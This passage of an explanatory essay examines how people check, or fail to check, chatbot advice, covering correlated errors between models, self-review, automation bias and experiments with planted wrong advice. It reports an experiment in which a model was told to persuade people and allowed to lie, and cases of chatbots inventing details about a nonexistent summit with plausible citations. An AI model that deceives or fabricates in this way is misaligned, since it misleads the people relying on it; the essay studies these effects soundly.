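The manager might give a flagged claim to a second model and trust the verdict if both agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

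> P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims pass both models. That share rises to about 3.3% if the correlation is 0.26 and about 4.2% if it is 0.36.

Those correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Choosing a model from another family reduced the correlation but barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. Measured another way, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers studied 15 models that anyone can download and run, and measured their internal activity on true-or-false claims. The figures may therefore differ for written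 answers from the leading commercial chatbots.

Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Their errors were so similar that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones:

> effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

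The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's majority was right only 72% of the time overall. But unanimous cases were probably easier, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, which may be debatable for ambiguous sentences.

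A majority vote can even discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

This suggests that the manager would do better to check every objection raised by several models than to count how many models agree. In Litvak's test, pooling the objections raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, and in the test by Nguyen and colleagues it raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3%. Pooling also collects the false alarms, so it makes sense only if she has time to check them.

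Even copies of the same model can reach usefully different conclusions. While searching for the HAWK attack, one copy of Mythos Preview rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

### Four ways to get a second check

The easiest option for the manager is to ask the model to review its own reply in the same conversation. However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output when they can correct the same error from someone else. Across 14 models released for anyone to run, this "blind spot" affected 64.5% of such errors on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models evidently had the ability to correct these errors but did not use it.

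The cryptography research blog zkSecurity describes how Gemini found a bug in a cryptography paper when prompted to review the paper and then review its own review. This example shows that self-review can succeed, but not how often it does.

The manager could instead paste the text into a fresh conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall. One review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a second review there scored 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song, in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. Asking the same chat to "check again" may therefore give her a worse list of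 errors.

A different model may find different errors, but how well it finds errors matters at least as much. Zubeldia and colleagues report that, given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Someone who switched from GPT-5.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro for variety would have missed many errors.

A tool that checks sources can give a model information it lacks. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of misreported citations because its design forced it to open the cited papers, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have fetched those papers, but according to the records it never did. In machine learning, retrieval gave no clear advantage, probably because the models already knew that literature. The manager's contract and order dates aren't in any model's training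 data, so her task is more like the astrophysics one. She should attach the documents and require a quotation from them for each objection.

### When the checker needs checking

Someone has to check a model's objections, since they can be wrong, but confirming a specific objection is often much easier than finding it. Experts missed the HAWK attack for two years, yet a program could demonstrate it. The manager may not have thought to compare the memo's date with the contract, but she can do it in a minute once the model flags the discrepancy.

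Some objections are hard to confirm even when they are specific. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. The attack assumes the attacker can obtain 2¹⁰⁵ chosen encryptions, so nobody can run it. The model devised it in about a week, but Anthropic reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

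If the model mentions the moulds, the manager can confirm their cost with one phone call. But confirming every objection on a list doesn't show that the list is complete, as Litvak's seven undetected deletions illustrate. The manager should ask the engineer who will fit the housings about missing considerations too.

When assumptions are contested, people may accept the same facts and still disagree about what follows. Even when everyone accepts that an error is real, they can disagree about how serious it is. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, their checker had marked 76 as potentially serious and the researchers marked 86, but both marked only 62 of the same mistakes.

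Suppose the model's output includes the objection that last year's late deliveries don't show that the current supplier is unreliable. If two of 40 orders were late, one board member could attribute them to bad luck while another takes them as a warning about the supplier. Another verdict from a model won't resolve that disagreement, but the manager could ask both members what delivery record over the next three months would change their minds, and delay the decision if the contract allows it.

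## Measuring whether people notice wrong advice

A manager can check a contract date in a minute, but she will check only if something makes her doubt the model's reply. Surveys can't measure how often people catch mistakes, so researchers give people some deliberately wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

### Automation bias, reliance and sensible trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and describes the bias as "substituting an automated recommendation for vigilant reasoning". According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

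Scrutiny is hard to observe, so experiments usually measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies. It defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Trust is an attitude and doesn't always match behaviour. For example, a clerk may distrust a system that her employer makes her use.

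A single case of overreliance doesn't prove automation bias, because it can also result from sensible trust in a source that is usually right. Suppose a model's contract dates are correct 95% of the time, and a wrong date would waste ten minutes of the manager's time. She can reasonably accept the dates without checking them, even though she will sometimes accept a wrong one. If a wrong date would tie her to the old supplier for another year, accepting them unchecked would be careless.

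Sensible trust also isn't appropriate reliance in the strict sense. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results but is only complying with it. Her results would get worse as soon as the system became less accurate.

### Why a test needs planted errors

In ordinary use, nobody knows which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and there may be few of them. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time makes about two errors in 100 answers. Those errors probably fall on difficult questions, where people struggle too, so a low catch rate might reflect how hard the questions are more than how well people notice errors. Researchers avoid these problems by planting errors at random, so that some participants get right advice on a question and others get wrong advice on the same question.

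Studies of whether people notice wrong advice also have to record how often people reject right advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is no help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as appropriate only when people both follow advice that is helpful and don't follow advice that isn't.

Ideally, participants also give an answer before they see the advice. Otherwise, someone who gives the same wrong answer as the chatbot may have followed its advice or made the mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when someone's first answer already agrees with the advice. But answering first may change how people treat the advice, which is why some designers use it as a safeguard.

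### Telling good judgment from general suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, combines the two override rates into one measure of judgment. Imagine that each answer leaves the user with some amount of doubt, and that she overrides it when her doubt passes a threshold. If she can tell wrong answers from right ones, the wrong ones will cause more doubt on average. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

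> d′ = z(override rate when wrong) − z(override rate when right)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A user who overrides 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2. A user who overrides 84% of both catches just as many errors, but her d′ is 0 because she rejects right answers equally often.

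A person's threshold for overriding advice can change while her sensitivity stays the same. For example, a warning that chatbots make mistakes might lead her to override more right answers as well as more wrong ones, without making her any better at telling them apart.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this approach on 10 datasets in which people received a machine's answer on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer or spotting faked videos. People kept their own first answer 80% of the time when the machine's answer was different and wrong, but they also rejected the machine's answer 66% of the time when it was different and right. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.43. The machines were right 77% of the time overall, so this general suspicion did people more harm than good.

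These systems gave a label or a probability, sometimes with an explanation. A chatbot gives its reasons in fluent prose and answers follow-up questions, which might make people more willing to accept what it says.

### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was often wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on whether people notice wrong advice. Each participant answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

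Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked on each puzzle, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Because the researchers controlled its accuracy, the results don't depend on how well a 2024 model solves puzzles. They may still depend on how the model writes, and newer models may explain a wrong answer more convincingly.

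In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without a chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62.

Shaw and Nave don't report d′, so this value was calculated by putting their pooled rates into the formula. It is approximate because pooling treats all the participants as one person. It implies that a randomly chosen wrong answer would cause more doubt than a randomly chosen right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who couldn't tell them apart. People in this experiment were probably no worse at judging advice than those in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, even though their catch rate was 20%, compared with 80% in that data. The comparison is rough because Shaw and Nave did not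 ask for a first answer.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The last two figures include puzzles on which people chose not to consult it.

The 79.8% figure makes the harm look larger than it was, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of them. If the whole drop came from those consultations, the advice replaced what would have been a right answer with a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In most other cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong without it.

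People can notice that advice is wrong and still not find the right answer. When people in the three experiments consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time and gave the right answer 19.7% of the time. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in the first experiment, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. Part of that 11.7-point rise was justified. About half of the chatbot's answers were right, so people with access must have answered roughly 51% of the puzzles correctly, about five points more than those without it. But their confidence rose by more than twice as much as their accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

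In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. They were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, though each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds that their own answer was correct. A user might therefore treat her confidence as weak evidence that she is right, but not as evidence that the chatbot is.

### When access helps despite the errors

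In the first experiment, deference to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong, so the overall effect of deference depends on how often the chatbot is right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) sums up the experiment by saying that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI," which leaves out the gains that deference produced.

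Suppose that the chatbot is right with probability p and that people behave as they did in the experiment. Access then raises their average accuracy if:

> p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5 > 45.8
>
> p > 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 36%

A chatbot that was wrong on more than half of the puzzles could still have helped the average participant. People working alone were 45.8% accurate, so someone who copied every chatbot answer would match them if the chatbot were also 45.8% accurate. The actual break-even accuracy is lower because participants rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

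A low catch rate can therefore go together with much better results. If a chatbot was right 90% of the time, people's average accuracy would be about 67%, even if they followed four in five of the wrong answers they received. They would lose more accuracy by not asking the chatbot than by following its wrong answers, since a person who copied every answer would get 90%.

The calculation assumes that people would treat an accurate chatbot as they treated this one. They might instead consult it more often, which would increase the benefit, or stop looking for errors once these became rare. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If the manager uses a model for 50 small decisions and one large one, its help with the small ones may not make up for a mistake about the large one.

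People who do better alone need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from its advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They answered 64.2% correctly without the chatbot, 81.0% with right advice and 45.5% with wrong advice, so the chatbot had to be right about 53% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. For the group without pay or feedback, this break-even point was about 31%. The 53% figure is uncertain because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. It could be anywhere from about 34% to 71% based on the margin of error in that baseline alone.

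### Cognitive surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. They also describe surrender as a broader habit of depending on the machine than automation bias, a term they use for particular errors.

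Their experiments can't measure this difference directly. The researchers counted a trial as surrender when a participant followed a wrong answer, and as offloading when a participant rejected the wrong answer and answered correctly. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer and found it convincing would count as surrendering, as would one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

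Many participants may instead have trusted the chatbot for good reason. Nobody told them that it would be wrong about half the time, and ChatGPT had probably served them well before. Suppose that a participant's answer differs from the chatbot's, and that anyone who gets the puzzle wrong gives the same tempting answer. Then exactly one of the two is right. If the participant is right 45.8% of the time, the chatbot is right half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the chatbot is the one that is right is:

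> (0.5 × 0.542) / (0.5 × 0.542 + 0.5 × 0.458) ≈ 54%

If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, the chance would be 91%. In both cases, the average participant with no other information would do better to accept its answer. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is more accurate than the person.

But participants had other information, because a minute of arithmetic is enough to solve the bat-and-ball puzzle. The third experiment, with 450 people, gives some evidence that they could have caught more errors than they did. If so, trust explains only why they didn't try. In the table, override rates cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and d′ is calculated from those pooled rates.

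| | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

Participants who received pay and feedback earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly. They overrode twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as the comparison group did, and fewer of its right ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told wrong answers from right ones, was 1.22, compared with about 0.31 in the comparison group. This suggests that they examined the chatbot's answers more carefully, since suspicion alone would have made them override more right answers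 too.

People who received pay and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave argue that if people deferred because they believed the chatbot was accurate, feedback should have made them defer less. They take the remaining deference as evidence of surrender. But each person could use the chatbot on only six puzzles, so they typically saw three or fewer wrong answers, and fewer still if they didn't always consult it. Those few errors are little evidence against a long experience of useful answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, since the same people received both.

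Under time pressure, d′ was slightly below zero, as if people rejected right answers more readily than wrong ones. This is probably an artefact, because the researchers counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, and some of those puzzles may also have counted as overrides. The timed and untimed groups also showed no statistically significant difference in how selectively they followed the advice.

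### Whether trust follows a chatbot's record

People should trust a source less when it keeps being wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In one experiment, with 420 students, about half talked with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each of these students, the model argued for either the right answer or the wrong answer on all of the first four questions they discussed.

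The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On this question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants who ended up agreeing with the model.

| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Participant saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
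| Participant did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied far less on a model that had kept making mistakes, as we would expect if their trust were reasonable. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference, although here too participants had felt sure of their own answers to the four earlier questions. Most requests for advice resemble the second situation. The manager may learn next year whether changing supplier was wise, but she will never learn how staying would have turned out.

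Reasonable trust can also lead people to accept wrong advice. After watching the model get four questions right, two-thirds of people let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a chatbot mostly starts high and falls when it makes visible mistakes, rather than growing with success. This experiment only partly fits that conclusion, since seeing a good record confirmed seems to have made people easier to persuade (67% against 38%).

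People who are unsure have the most reason to ask for advice, but in experiments by Jones and colleagues, they were also the least able to tell whether it was true. Across the combined experiments, participants who were 90% sure of their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to change it when the model argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among those who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point.

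In these conversations, the model was told to persuade people and allowed to lie, so it probably misled a larger share of them than an ordinary chatbot would by mistake. Across the experiment, conversations persuaded people of the wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a single line that stated the wrong answer without any argument. A chatbot's arguments can evidently override what people know, even when their first answer was right.

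### When the best answer is "I don't know"

The puzzles and two-choice questions required an answer, but people making decisions can often wait or say they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let participants decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely describe online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

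In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask for the model's answer declined 3% of the time. When the model's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results, the share of "I don't know" answers fell similarly, from 35% to 1%.

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants who had no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The model's answers must have replaced some that people would have got right, because extra guessing alone can't reduce the number of right answers. Confidence still rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

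Small payments helped somewhat, even without feedback. Participants in some groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". Among those with access to AI, this raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 11% to 16% in another. In both experiments, people also asked for the model's answer less often. Pay alone can make people more careful, which was unclear from the puzzle experiments.

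In the first of those experiments, people with AI were less cautious and also lost more money. They declined only 2% of the questions and answered 17% correctly, losing about 38 cents on average over the six questions. People without AI declined 21% and answered 33% correctly, losing about 8 cents. Both groups would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

When advice is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may have learned the answer. The experiments ruled this out by using questions that the model gets wrong, so they show that a fluent answer can make people stop admitting ignorance even when it gives them no knowledge.

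The same choice means that the results can't show whether access to AI makes people worse off overall. The questions are not a fair sample of what people ask. In July 2026, the researchers put them to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three failed on the hardest but were frequently right on the others. Suppose that people given right advice would answer correctly 90% of the time, an invented but plausible figure. Access would then raise average accuracy once the model was right on about 23% of the questions:

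> (27.5 − 9.2) / (90 − 9.2) ≈ 23%

The results also don't show that participants were unreasonable. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could have known when they asked, and participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who has forgotten a film also can't find the error by thinking harder, as she could with the bat-and-ball problem. The model's unreliability therefore doesn't rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for the fall in "I don't know" answers, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does.

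A fairer test would mix questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong, and record whether people say "I don't know" only to the ones it gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people's admissions of ignorance fall as much when the advice is usually correct. Even a mixed test would need an answer key, which often doesn't exist for the advice doctors and consultants receive.

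## Errors in open-ended professional advice

The manager's firm makes three lamps, and one of them sells badly. She uploads last year's accounts to a chatbot, asks what to do about that lamp and receives this reply:

> Stop making the wall lamp. It brought in €400,000 last year. Materials, labour and delivery cost €310,000, and its share of the rent and office salaries was €130,000, so it lost €40,000. Its sales have fallen for two years, while the other two lamps made a profit.

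Every statement about the wall lamp matches the accounts, and the arithmetic is correct. But the firm would pay the same rent and office salaries without the lamp, so dropping it would reduce profit by the €90,000 a year that it contributes towards them (€400,000 − €310,000).

### Why nothing looks wrong

The reply does not address whether the rent and salaries would fall. A reader can catch a wrong date by checking it against the contract, but an omission leaves no statement to check. The manager could check all four amounts against the accounts, find them correct and become more confident in bad advice.

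The argument also depends on an assumption that the reply never states:

> change in profit = costs that would disappear − sales that would disappear

If dropping the lamp eliminated all €440,000 of its costs, profit would rise by €40,000. If it eliminated only the €310,000 for materials, labour and delivery, profit would fall by €90,000. The recommendation is right only if the firm could save more than €90,000 of the €130,000 in rent and salaries, or use the freed space and staff for something more profitable. The €40,000 loss seems like a sufficient reason to stop until someone writes down the assumption that all the costs would disappear. The manager can then test that assumption by reading the lease.

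An accountant would probably notice the problem at once, but a manager with the same training would have had less need to ask for advice. Jones and colleagues found the same difficulty with factual questions, where the people least sure of their answers were also the worst at telling whether the model's advice was true.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The questions were closed, and the first ten suggestions were always right, which encouraged trust. Each suggestion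 was only a rating on a standard scale, so experts can follow wrong advice even without persuasive prose.

### Doctors who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

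Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
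| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages for the second group include three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of a flawed recommendation. If these doctors did as well as the others on the sound cases, their average score on the flawed ones, x, follows from the overall figure:

> (84.9 + x) / 2 = 73.3, so x = 61.7

The same calculation gives 61.7% for first-choice diagnoses. On that assumption, doctors still reached the right diagnosis in most cases where the advice was wrong. Their score on the flawed cases would be higher than 61.7% if noticing an error also made them distrust some of the sound advice. However, only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger than the averages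 suggest.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that it resembles the known effect of inaccurate information from any source. A referral letter written by a person can also mislead a doctor if it names the wrong disease. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, uses the difference in scores to measure automation bias, but the same difference could appear if doctors trusted ChatGPT no more than they trust a colleague.

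Two more groups would help decide between these readings. They would receive the same sound and flawed recommendations, word for word, but as notes from another doctor:

> extra effect of the machine = fall in score from ChatGPT's errors − fall in score from a colleague's identical errors

A result near zero would support Zwaan and colleagues, and a clearly positive one would support Qazi and colleagues. Adding a group that received no advice would separately show whether doctors with partly flawed advice do worse than doctors working alone. The sound advice on three cases may have helped the advised doctors as much as the errors on the other three harmed them.

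Even this design wouldn't isolate the effect of fluent writing, because the colleague's notes would be just as fluent. Many people suspect that fluent writing makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, information about a chatbot's accuracy might make them more careful. If any wrong suggestion can mislead them, they may need to write down their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested prompts to doctors in a trial with ChatGPT-5.1, again using planted errors.

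Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations assisted by a chatbot called PreA with notes from consultations without it. It found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and a classifier trained to tell the notes apart did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weak evidence of their ability to catch errors, because they would write similar notes whether they rejected a bad suggestion or never read it.

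### Consultants and a misleading business case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an influential experiment on business advice with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. About two-thirds had access to GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the rest worked without AI. The study was released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Several generations of models appeared in between, so its results are best treated as historical.

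About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated much more highly.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if a consultant just pasted in the material. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews with company insiders changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The advice about the wall lamp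 fails similarly, because its figures are right but it lacks the one fact needed to interpret them.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training consisted of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively. Consultants who received it were less accurate than those with GPT-4 alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Learning to write better requests may have made people readier to rely on the replies, which would fit the shorter time they spent. Because the training taught people to get more out of the model, this result doesn't mean that teaching them to look for errors would fail. The trial by Qazi and colleagues doesn't show whether such teaching works either, because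 every doctor in it had received training.

Of the consultants with GPT-4, 70.6% still chose the right brand, but this figure doesn't measure how many caught an error by the model. Some may never have asked it which brand to choose, and others may have guided it towards the interviews and received the right answer.

The coherence scores suggest why a second reader, such as a chief executive choosing the best-argued note, might not catch a bad recommendation. The graders did not know which brand was right and judged only how clear, persuasive and well reasoned each note was. Notes written with GPT-4 scored higher even when they were wrong. After adjustment for differences between participants, wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points more than wrong notes written without it, which averaged 5.3. Their average was therefore roughly 7, compared with about 6 for right notes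 written without AI. This estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand.

The consultants had reason to take care, because their performance affected how the firm recognised their work and possibly their bonuses. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task of this kind, and they selected it because GPT-4 failed at it. The experiment shows that good professionals can do worse with a model than without one, but not how often that happens in ordinary consulting. A current model might well notice the clue that GPT-4 missed.

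### When length and references stand in for quality

The graders at Boston Consulting Group had instructions to reward a coherent argument. Presentation may also influence readers who are looking for mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three people evaluated replies from four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three rounds. Two analysts then compared the evaluations with the replies. All five belonged to the research team and worked in communication technology, so they were experienced academic readers but not specialists in most of the subjects they judged.

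In one request, the traveller wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could go only in mid-May. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times. It mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May, so the traveller could easily miss the fact they most needed. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this kind.

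In another case, DeepSeek's chatbot planned a journey to a meeting and allowed spare time for reaching the departure station but none for reaching the meeting. The evaluators rated the reply mostly positively. Oliveira and colleagues think the evaluators were rewarding its length and apparent effort.

In the last round, the evaluators' specific task was to report errors, and the questions were about things that don't exist. When asked how a UNESCO charter on AI education had changed, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes drawn from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, perhaps because the correct opening made the rest seem trustworthy.

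The evaluators also tended to give more credit to replies with many references, whether or not the sources were relevant. Gemini described the results of a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, and it cited credible sources about the summit's supposed themes. These sources existed, unlike the fabricated citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court, so a reader who opened one would have to notice that it never mentioned the summit.

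Three evaluators are too few to estimate how often people miss such errors. The researchers also didn't show anyone a shorter version of the same reply or one without references, so they can't establish that the length or the references caused the lenient ratings. They cite research by Steyvers and colleagues, also from 2025, which found that longer answers increase people's trust even when the answers are less accurate.

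### Forecasts that followed the trend

A chatbot can also influence a decision through an assumption that nobody planted. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. The journalist Aytun Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. Some then discussed the shares in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT alone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

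Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to other executives lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion groups' revisions proved more accurate.

The result for accuracy depends heavily on what Nvidia's shares did that month. If a person's first forecast is F and the final price is P, the average revisions bring the forecast closer to the price only under these conditions:

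> raising it by $5.11 helps if P > F + $2.56
>
> lowering it by $2.20 helps if P < F − $1.10

If the price had ended $10 above the typical first forecast, the same advice from ChatGPT would have made people more accurate, and the discussions would have made them less accurate. Having hundreds of forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers compared all of them with one price on one day. The shift towards optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the final price.

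The comparison also changed two things at once, because members of one group worked alone with ChatGPT while members of the other worked together without it. Hearing several forecasts can improve accuracy by itself, much as pooling votes did after the debates. A third group whose members revised their forecasts alone and without ChatGPT would have helped separate the two effects.

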